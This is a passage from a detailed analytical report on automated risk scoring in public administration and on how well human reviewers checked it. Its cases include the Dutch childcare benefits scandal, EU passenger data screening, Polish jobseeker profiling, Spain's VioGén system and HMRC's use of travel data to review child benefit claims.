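Parents who couldn't repay the debt at once could ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford, but the division refused one to anybody it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. The ministry later admitted that staff often applied that label without enough evidence, or too readily once a debt passed a certain amount. Officials thus took large debts, which strict rules had produced, as a sign of bad faith. Some families had to live on less than the subsistence minimum. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare benefit the division reviewed after the model selected them, 2,023 later received the label of intent or gross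 negligence.

The reviewers' conclusions also went back into the model as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If staff recorded the parent who was €100 short as an incorrect case, the model learned to rate similar applications as high-risk. The share of reviews that went against the parent, 63%, is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy, because it partly reflects how well the model had learned to predict the decisions of officials who were applying the rules too strictly.

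An official who wanted to forgive a €100 shortfall would have been working against the whole organisation. According to the ministry, reviewers had some freedom over what evidence to request, but the strict reading was the division's general practice. The data protection authority's report also cites an advisory committee that found the division had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

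### The model's share of the harm

The model mainly affected which parents were harmed, and the strict rules affected how severely. If the division had chosen the same number of files at random but kept its strict rules, officials would have checked a different set of parents, any of whom could still have lost the whole benefit over a small shortfall. If it had kept the model but applied the rules in proportion to the mistake, officials would have checked the same parents, but most small mistakes would have led to small debts.

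The model disproportionately selected vulnerable people. A second letter to parliament, by Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), reported that staff had reviewed about 79,000 people selected by the model across both benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented in this group compared with all benefit recipients. The letter also disclosed that one indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was meant to show how long they had been in the country. The division had dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions, but the age of the number could have had some of the same effect.

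Many victims came to the division's attention in other ways. Between 2013 and 2019, a special team in the tax administration investigated childcare businesses that it suspected of organising fraud, and the benefits division could then review the parents who used them. Officials chose the businesses. In December 2021, the ministry told parliament that the model had played no part in these investigations. The April 2022 letter corrected that statement. Staff had added risk scores to the assessments of a screening team, which could pass them on to the investigators. The mistake was avoidable, because the tax administration had already told the data protection authority that the investigators used the scores.

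In September 2022 the government checked the 74,288 people it then counted as selected by the model against the compensation office's records. The office had recognised 4,477 of them (6%) as victims. Most of the 74,288 were claiming rent benefit, however, while the scandal was about childcare benefit. In the agency's later figures, 22% of people selected over childcare benefit were recognised victims (4,451 of 20,022), compared with less than 2% of those selected over rent benefit.

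The 22% figure shows that the model's selections and the scandal overlapped far more than the government's comparison implied. Even so, it does not show that the model caused the parents' losses, because a parent could have been harmed in a different year or through an investigation of her childcare provider.

### Why human review did not make the data use lawful

The data protection authority first investigated the use of nationality data and a possible breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. It eventually fined the finance minister under Articles 5 and 6, which require all use of personal data to be fair and to have a legal basis. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November, imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for three uses of nationality data.

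| Use of nationality | Period fined | Discriminatory as well as unnecessary? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2016 – June 2020 | No such finding | €750,000 |
| Dutch or non-Dutch as an indicator in the model | March 2016 – October 2018 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
| Nationality in investigations of organised fraud | January 2016 – February 2019 | Yes | €1,000,000 |

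The division needed some information about nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But recording only whether a parent was Dutch did not show whether a foreign parent met that condition. The authority described a better indicator, which would show whether the person was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or was from elsewhere with a valid residence permit. Since this was less intrusive and more relevant, the yes-or-no indicator was not necessary, and processing that is not necessary for a public task has no legal basis under Article 6.

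A reviewer could not repair this breach, because it happened when the model used the nationality field to rank the application, before anybody opened the file. At most the reviewer could make sure that the final decision was right, but the checks would still have been unfairly distributed. In an invented example, a Dutch group and a non-Dutch group each send in 1,000 applications, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. The model sends 50 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applications to reviewers who never make a mistake, but within each group it selects no better than chance. The reviewers find five errors among the Dutch applications and ten among the others, and they hold up 45 correct Dutch applications and 90 correct non-Dutch ones. Every decision is right, yet non-Dutch parents whose applications are correct are twice as likely to face the delay and the demand for documents.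 Anyone who looked only at the number of errors found might also wrongly conclude that non-Dutch parents make twice as many.

Second nationalities were even less relevant to human review. Dutch citizens qualify regardless of any other nationality, yet in May 2018 the system still recorded the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, and reviewers could see this sensitive information. The authority had advised against keeping such data in 2012. When it asked the tax administration about the data in July 2017, the director-general replied that the system held no second nationalities for Dutch applicants. The division did not correct this until April 2019, and the authority treated the false answer as a reason for a higher fine.

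Officials were more directly responsible for the second set of breaches. Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record-breaking GDPR fine* (2022) describes the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV) as in effect a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It listed 270,000 people, according to the news agency AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), and the authority's chairman said that for more than six years the tax administration had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters. The authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million in April 2022.

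The authority found six violations. IAPP's *Dutch DPA issues its highest fine* (2022) names four: the list had no legal basis, its purpose had not been defined in advance, some of its information was wrong, and the tax administration kept information too long. The GDPR articles listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* indicate that the other two concerned security and the duty to consult the data protection officer during an impact assessment.

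In the benefits division, an employee chose by hand which fraud signals to enter in FSV. Staff also put about half of the people registered there on a separate watch list, and the ministry could not explain why they had chosen those people and not others. For a long time, officials manually checked every application and every reported change from people on the watch list, under the same strict rules. Each check was another chance to lose the benefit over a missing receipt, although human review is usually supposed to protect the claimant. The conclusions then went into the model's training examples, so an unfounded suspicion in FSV could affect other people's scores.

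### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam later tried to avoid these faults in Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for closer investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* examined the project in 2025. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and used 15 other characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Tests on past cases still showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap narrowed.

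The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it. The bias test on old files had not predicted how the model would treat new ones, which is a good reason to run a pilot before relying on a system. The city had also required a comparison between the software and the staff who already did the job, a condition the childcare model never had to meet.

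### What a promise of a human decision leaves out

Dutch public bodies now publish registers of their algorithms, partly in response to the scandal. Entries often include the reassurance that an official makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one such entry, for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written from the legislation, rather than learning from past cases, and the caseworker can depart from the result.

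The researchers interviewed city staff and held workshops in which participants drew maps of everything that affects a decision, from the databases to the complaints office. They then used a safety engineering method to work out how a claimant might wrongly lose benefits. Four of the eight participants came from the city, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

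One participant, a legal adviser, pointed out that the entry stresses the caseworker's final say but cannot show their working conditions. Caseworkers may have little time for each case. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check, while agreeing takes no extra effort. Caseworkers may also trust the tool too much because it seems only to apply the law. The result can be wrong even if the software's rules are flawless. In one of the study's scenarios, Avola relies on an outdated record in the population register, the caseworker does not notice, and an eligible person gets nothing.

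A complaint might not expose the pattern, because the city passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the register, the city has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the findings are not included. The researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which contained no evidence of violations. In response to a question on the form about how the city measures errors, the city wrote that they do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues also note that the city did not track error metrics, so it is unclear how anyone knew that errors were marginal.

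This is a study of missing information, and it does not show that Avola's caseworkers fail to catch mistakes. The researchers did not include caseworkers or claimants, and their scenarios are hypothetical. A city could answer most of their questions by adding a few figures to the register:

- how often caseworkers depart from the tool's result, and in whose favour
- how long they spend on a case
- whether they must justify disagreeing but not agreeing
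- how many planted errors they catch, a test that the Dutch regulator's guidance already suggests

The childcare benefits division could have given a respectable answer to the first of these with its figure of 37%. To show what its reviewers were doing, it would also have needed to report how many parents lost their entire benefit over a small shortfall.

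## Air passenger screening and jobseeker profiling: how often officials change the result

Reviewers of Dutch childcare benefit applications disagreed with the risk model in 37% of cases. The rate was much higher in European air passenger screening, where staff have in some years discarded more than 80% of the computer's matches, and much lower in Polish job centres, where clerks reportedly changed fewer than one in 100 of the categories that a computer gave to unemployed people. These figures are better evidence that the Polish clerks did not review properly than that the passenger screening staff did.

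### How passenger matching works

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which may contain the itinerary, contact details, payment method, seat and baggage. The passenger or a travel agent enters much of this information, and nobody verifies it. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to national Passenger Information Units for flights into and out of the EU, and lets member countries include flights within the EU. The units may use the records only to combat terrorism and serious crime.

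The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's early years, explains that the records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. It can also compare them with preset criteria, rules that describe suspicious travel. A rule might pick out passengers who paid cash at the last moment for a route that drug traffickers often use, or whose luggage does not fit the length of their stay.

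When a passenger's data match a database record, the reviewer mostly has to check whether the passenger is the person in the record. In Germany, false matches often came from similar spellings of names, and many records lacked a date of birth, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). A reviewer who finds the missing date can usually tell whether the match is correct. A match with preset criteria is harder to check because the passenger may really have paid cash for a last-minute ticket, and the reviewer has to judge whether there is an innocent reason, such as a funeral.

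Under the directive, staff must review every match individually and "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority. That authority may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger on the automated result alone.

### Five matches in six

A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the constitutional court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In its judgment of 21 June 2022 (C-817/19), the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It cited European Commission data from 2018 and 2019 in which individual review had found the match wrong for "at least five out of six individuals identified". The Commission had published the data as percentages of all passengers, which the table converts.

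| Per 100,000 passengers | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 250 | 40 | 210 | 84% |
| 2019 | 590 | 110 | 480 | 81% |

The Court's figure of at least five in six, or about 83%, is slightly too high for 2019. Some discarded matches were also correct about the person, because some countries tell their units not to pass on a match if the alert concerns an offence that the directive does not cover.

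European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the error rate is ample evidence that the automated analysis does not suit its purpose. The CJEU disagreed, because the software had already helped to identify passengers who presented a risk. But the court accepted that the system's suitability "essentially depends on" the proper functioning of the human check.

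Terrorists and serious criminals are so rare among passengers that even a good system would mostly flag other people, much as 85% of the flags were false in the invented benefit agency. The figure alone therefore does not support the campaigners' conclusion. The Court's reasoning also has a weakness, because the reviewers' conclusions determined which matches counted as wrong. "Five out of six" compares the software with the reviewers and cannot show that the reviewers were right. They may have discarded some genuine matches and passed on some mistaken ones.

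Even a perfect review intrudes on passengers' privacy. As the Court observed, a match leads staff to analyse the passenger's data carefully. In 2019, 480 in every 100,000 people had their data analysed in this way without the unit then passing on anything about them.

### Why the Court barred self-learning systems

The judgment requires reviewers to do more than compare names. Countries must give them clear, objective criteria, so that staff treat similar passengers alike. Reviewers may pass on a match only if they find grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and must hold it back if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. They must also document the review. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the police and customs must prefer the reviewer's.

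Reviewers can hardly do this without knowing why the computer produced the match. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and the CJEU held that this wording rules out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. The court added that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could make the individual review redundant. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy, since they would struggle to show that a result was discriminatory.

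Suppose a written rule flags a woman because she paid cash for a last-minute ticket. The reviewer knows which two facts to examine, sees that she booked with her parents for a three-day visit to their home town, and clears her. If a self-learning system flags her without giving a reason, the reviewer has to approve the result on trust or redo the assessment from scratch. The Dutch childcare reviewers had much the same problem, because nobody had told them why the model had picked a file.

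It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that learns from past data and then stays fixed. Such a model does not alter its own criteria, so they might count as "pre-determined". But if nobody can explain its matches, the Court's objection to opacity applies just as strongly.

Later guidance for reviewers is stricter. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) requires the link between flight data and serious crime to be based on facts and evidence, not on an officer's subjective expectation. Reviewers should check for that link again when they examine a match. With some exceptions, passengers should also receive enough information to question the lawfulness of both the automated processing and the human review. Information about the review is useful because an explanation of the software does not show whether the reviewer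 simply approved its output.

### German matches before and after the judgment

Germany's unit belongs to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The German government (Bundesregierung) told parliament how many matches the unit handled in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The table compares these figures with the earlier ones from *Passenger data at German police*. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

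| Year | Matches or cases before review | Left after review | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| 2020 | 78,179 | 5,347 | 93% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 58% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 59% |

The override rate may have fallen from over 90% to under 60% without any change in how carefully staff reviewed the computer's matches, because the earlier and later figures probably count different things. The earlier figures compare technical matches with people, and one passenger can produce several matches. The later ones group a passenger's matches on the same flight into a single case. In 2025 the unit also made 76,204 referrals about wanted objects, not people. If most of these were stolen or lost documents, the software could match an exact number instead of a name, which would probably produce fewer false matches.

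Staff did at least have time for a real review. The unit had filled 100 posts by June 2026. If everyone worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have nearly 40 minutes for each of the 2025 cases.

The airport results are better evidence of the reviewers' accuracy than the override rate is. In 2025 officers met 12,819 passengers and confirmed that they were the people in the alerts, including 1,556 wanted for arrest. Reviewers who picked matches at random would be unlikely to achieve that. But the Bundesregierung did not report how many passengers turned out to be the wrong person, and it had no results for the object referrals. Its figures also cannot include wanted people whose matches the reviewers had discarded.

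The figures are least informative about the preset criteria, where reviewers need the most judgement. Germany had 83 sets of criteria in use in October 2025, and they produced 4,615 cases that year, about 2% of the total. The government gives only a combined total for all the cases the unit passed on, so outsiders cannot calculate how often reviewers rejected those produced by the criteria.

### Polish job centres and Spanish police

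Poland's labour ministry introduced its profiling system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. It worked in four steps:

1. A job centre clerk entered a person's basic details, such as any disability and where they lived.
2. The clerk interviewed the person and chose each answer from a fixed list on the computer.
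3. The program gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points.
4. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for, such as training or an apprenticeship.

The questions were worded as open questions but had fixed answers. One asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and gave a choice of 22 answers, according to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The article reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

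The third profile did the most harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in it, which reduced their chances of getting help. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Many complained under general administrative law, but the clerk was the main safeguard built into the process.

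Clerks reportedly changed only about 0.58% of the profiles, or one in 170. This figure is less well documented than those for passengers, so it is safest to conclude only that changes were rare. The low rate does not show that staff agreed with the profiles. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks may have left profiles unchanged because they lacked time, worried about a supervisor's reaction or believed the computer was more objective. They may also have influenced the result earlier, by choosing interview answers that would help someone get training, and a record of overrides would not show this.

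Under the Court of Justice's later reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a profile that clerks almost never changed would probably count as an automated decision in itself. Polish critics used other arguments. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. The Polish Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in an act which data the tool could use. Profiling ended in 2019, in what the civil society report GISWatch calls a successful human rights intervention. The Commissioner's main objection, like the Dutch fines over nationality, did not depend on how carefully officials reviewed each case.

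Police in Spain also seldom change the computer's result. When a woman reports abuse by a partner or former partner, officers enter her answers to a questionnaire in VioGén, which scores her risk of further violence and so helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can raise the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, found that officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. The interior ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five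 million risk assessments. About 14% of women with a low score later reported further harm, and in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scored low or negligible. These figures do not show how many mistakes officers could have caught, because some women correctly scored as low risk will still be harmed, and the 55 may have come from a very large group. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

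### What an override rate can prove

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Two officials review the same outputs, and each changes 50 of them. Every output is either right or wrong, so changing a wrong one corrects it and changing a right one makes it wrong.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 45 | 5 |
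| Right outputs spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Errors left | 60 | 140 |

Without review, 100 errors would remain. Official A reduces that number by 40, while Official B increases it by 40. Official B does no better than someone who picks 50 outputs at random and changes them. A tenth of all outputs are wrong, so on average five of the 50 would be wrong ones.

If a system makes *E* errors and an official corrects *c* of them but changes *s* correct outputs to wrong ones, *E* − *c* + *s* errors remain after *c* + *s* overrides. The override rate therefore reflects only the total number of changes, *c* + *s*, while the value of the review depends on the difference, *c* − *s*.

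The rate at which officials change outputs still limits how many errors they can have corrected, so a very low rate is more informative than a high one. An official who changes 50 outputs cannot have corrected more than 50 errors. At the reported Polish rate, clerks would have changed about six outputs in 1,000, so at least 94 of the 100 errors would have remained even if every change had been right. If the Polish tool put only one person in 20 in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes, unless they also adjusted answers during the interview. The actual share may be lower, because with three profiles a clerk can replace one wrong profile with another.

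A high rate of changed results does not show that the changes are correct. Staff who review air passenger matches and discard five in six could be removing hundreds of false matches or losing many genuine ones.

### Measuring the reviewers

The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority suggest planting errors. An agency that also plants correct outputs can estimate both *c* and *s*. A passenger unit could invent some travellers whose names resemble those of wanted people but whose dates of birth differ, and others who do match, and put both kinds in the queue unmarked. The share of false matches that staff discard is an estimate of *c*, and the share of true matches they discard is an estimate of *s*. Laboratory experiments, such as those on face recognition, can use the same approach.

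The unit would need a fair number of planted errors. If staff catch 45 out of 100, their true detection rate probably lies between about 35% and 55%. With only a dozen, the estimate would be too imprecise to be useful. Supervisors would also have to remove the invented travellers before the police prepare to meet them. The main drawback is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially once staff learn what they look like.

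Re-checking a random sample avoids that problem because it uses real cases. Another official decides each case again, with more time and without seeing the earlier result. The official also needs independent evidence, which South Africa's appeal tribunal lacked.

The sample should include outputs that the reviewer left unchanged. In the invented example, re-checking each official's 50 changes is the quickest way to tell the officials apart, because 45 of A's changes were right and only five of B's. But it would not reveal the errors each official missed. A random 190 of the 950 unchanged outputs would contain about 11 errors for A and 19 for B. This would give the agency a rough idea of how many errors remained, but chance could easily hide the difference between A and B, so comparing individual officials would require a larger sample.

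Data protection rules can hinder these checks. The European Commission found that police and customs in some countries gave passenger units little feedback on the matches they received, and confidentiality was one explanation. In one country, the authorities argued that giving feedback on individual cases would mean processing personal data without a basis in national law. Germany now automatically deletes most passenger records after six months, which protects travellers but probably means that any re-check of discarded matches has to happen before then. Staff looking for wanted people whom the software missed would have to open the records of passengers who had never matched anything, which currently go unread.

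The lack of feedback is the easiest of these problems to solve. A reviewer who forwarded a name match to the police needs to know only whether the passenger was the right person, not what the police found in a search. The CJEU already requires units to document their reviews so that they can monitor themselves, and a national law could authorise the police to add that yes or no to the record.

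## British child benefit and travel data, 2024 to 2026

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, uses passenger records to look for parents who have moved abroad but still claim child benefit. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before HMRC contacted anyone. In 2025 HMRC dropped that check and suspended payments to 23,794 families, most of whom were entitled to the money. The two rounds are close to a test of the same data match with and without the payroll check, although HMRC also made other changes between them.

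About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, and they generally have to live in the UK. HMRC may hear nothing between approving a claim for a newborn and the child turning 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, cites HMRC's estimate in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. HMRC originally attributed only £10 million to £30 million a year of this to people who had left the country.

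### The 2024 pilot

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before a flight leaves. The records therefore include people who then miss the flight or cancel the trip. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. The pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, took account of this warning:

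1. HMRC sent the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed 79 of them for routine reasons, such as a claimant who had died or was already under enquiry.
4. Experienced staff searched the payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the others still worked in the UK, and removed another 527.
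5. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

The fourth step, verification, took some judgement. A payroll entry may be an occupational pension or a salary from an international employer, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living abroad.

HMRC found 2,245 of the 3,656 claimants ineligible and 1,411 eligible, so 39% of the suspensions affected families who were entitled to the money. HMRC cleared 1,938 people in all, 527 of them (27%) through the earlier payroll check. If those 527 were eligible, the 27% is a rare real-world measure of the share of false positives that a check by officials removes. It is far below the 80% assumed for the invented benefit agency. The staff may still have done their job well, because payroll records do not cover people who are self-employed or out of work.

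HMRC considered the pilot a success. The pilot found fraud or error 61% of the time, compared with about half the time in HMRC's other child benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that a full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* gave an even better result, in which only 933 families were eligible and nearly three-quarters of those contacted had broken the rules. The number of eligible families later rose by 478 because of late evidence or corrected records.

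### How the check disappeared

HMRC had planned to run the larger scheme with staff from tax credits, an older benefit, who were used to compliance work. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. In May 2025, a workshop of operations, policy and analytical staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, so that HMRC would do it only after stopping payments. Internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of this change. An agency that designs a check for skilled staff can easily lose that safeguard if it has to operate without them.

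The workshop also approved a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC wanted more information because some people who move there keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The form grew from 14 questions on five pages to 73 questions on 14 pages, and HMRC did not test it. HMRC believes most of the families received this version but could not tell the auditors how many.

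The third change was that the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. The share of claimants matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun. A trip several years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives now, and some of the trips took place before the child was born.

As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, but it did so for more than six times as many families. *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, published by the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. There are no passport checks on the Irish land border, so HMRC wrote that it had "no record of your return". A supermarket worker received a similar letter about a five-day holiday he had taken two years earlier,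 although he had flown out of and back into Heathrow.

Calls from claimants began to rise in early October, and HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most in any week, before it stopped at the end of the month. It had been monitoring total complaints about child benefit, which did not rise.

### Comparing the two rounds

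The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026. The percentages are shares of the matches HMRC investigated after the routine exclusions.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
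| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Families whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

The pilot's two success rates, 54% and 61%, describe the same 2,245 people. They made up 54% of all the matches investigated and 61% of the enquiries that remained after the payroll check, which removed about 12% of the original matches.

The missing payroll check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because the comparison counts families cleared by payroll records in both rounds. Moving the check affected whether a family lost its money before HMRC discovered the mistake, not how many of the matched families were entitled.

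HMRC's explanation is that from late October it let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also used a simpler payroll check than in the pilot, and the simpler check tended to favour the claimant. If either change let through people who had emigrated, the true share of ineligible claimants was higher than 38%.

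The longer search period may have lowered the true share of ineligible people by bringing in more who had long since returned. The pilot's 54% could also be too high, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply and counted them as ineligible, although some may have missed the letter or distrusted it. In the rollout, press coverage and four extra weeks to respond probably produced more replies. HMRC could have measured the effect of telephone confirmation by later requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared that way. Without such a sample, nobody can say how much of the gap each change caused.

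The early figures were even less reliable. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reported that by 30 November HMRC had confirmed 63% of the families as eligible and only 4% as ineligible. Eligible families tend to answer quickly, while HMRC must wait for deadlines to pass before closing other cases. HMRC had also counted some cases where it had never opened an enquiry. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the letter of 13 March that corrected the totals to 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible.

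By late July, HMRC had found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). The ineligible total had risen from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after the deadlines for evidence, which suggests that many of the people ruled ineligible had not replied. The total then fell by about 300 as HMRC reconsidered cases.

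At least 5,327 of the 14,400 eligible families, or 37%, would have kept their payments if HMRC had first run even the simplified payroll check. Others may also have been on a payroll but proved their case before HMRC brought the check back. Many thousands would still have lost their money because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. That order probably did at least as much harm as the missing check, which has received much of the blame.

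### Northern Ireland and the limits of a pilot

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland and found 744 (90%) eligible. In PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), an HMRC director suggests that the pilot missed the problem because it probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland.

This is not a convincing excuse. If 90% of 140 cases had been false positives, about 126 families would have been eligible, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Separating the pilot's results by region could therefore have revealed the problem, unless the narrower 12-month search and better payroll check had hidden it. Anyone who knew that people in Belfast often fly from Dublin could have predicted it without statistics. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC helps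 to fund, said it would have warned HMRC if asked.

### Repairs, savings and the second rollout

HMRC brought back a payroll check by the end of October, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It apologised, backdated payments to eligible families and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cites the low number of complaints and compensation payments as a sign of how claimants fared, but many people will not make a separate claim for compensation after getting their benefit back. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 telephone calls about the rollout, almost one for every family whose payments it had suspended.

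HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, from a larger number of enquiries, and £366 million over five years. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be lower than the roughly £350 million given in the 2024 budget.

The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case. HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments. If they do not reply, it waits another month before ending the claim. The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC excludes cases where the child was born after the trip, and people in Northern Ireland who left the UK through the Irish Republic. The mother who flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin does not clearly fit that second exclusion, so a trip like hers may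 still produce a flag, though a payroll record might clear her.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. It found almost half of the closed cases ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39% in the first rollout. However, the denominator for the 39% includes the 5,327 families whom payroll records cleared, while HMRC now removes such families before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's rate would be about 51%, so the share of claimants found ineligible in the second rollout is so far no larger.

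The new process is still much better for the families HMRC no longer contacts and for those who keep their money while they reply. The rate may also rise, because the cases that closed early in the first rollout were mostly eligible.

### What the accuracy duty required

British law imposes the same accuracy duty as EU law, including taking every reasonable step to correct errors. Accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation uses the data. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

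A travel record can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. One woman in the rollout missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The airline's record correctly showed that she had booked, but it was wrong as evidence that she had left the country. The mother who returned through Dublin had left, but the Home Office's data did not include her return. A single parent in Yorkshire learned that she had supposedly moved to Spain, but any record of that journey was false, because she had no passport and had never been there.

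HMRC could not make airlines record who boarded, but it knew the records showed intended travel, so it had reason to confirm the inference before acting on it. Repeating the payroll check seems no more than a reasonable step, since HMRC already held the data and had checked them in the pilot. It could also have written that someone had booked a flight and asked whether they had taken it. Instead, HMRC told the Belfast mother in its letter that it had information showing she had left.

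HMRC's best reply is that the match only opened an enquiry, which then tested whether the match was accurate. This is a fairly good defence of decisions to end a claim, because staff had asked for evidence by then. It does not justify suspensions, which took effect before the family had received that request.

Dropping the payroll check also made the process more intrusive. HMRC asked families for three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. It could have settled thousands of these cases from its own payroll records, without seeing anyone's spending or health information. Data minimisation and accuracy were both reasons to check those records first. The second rollout no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors.

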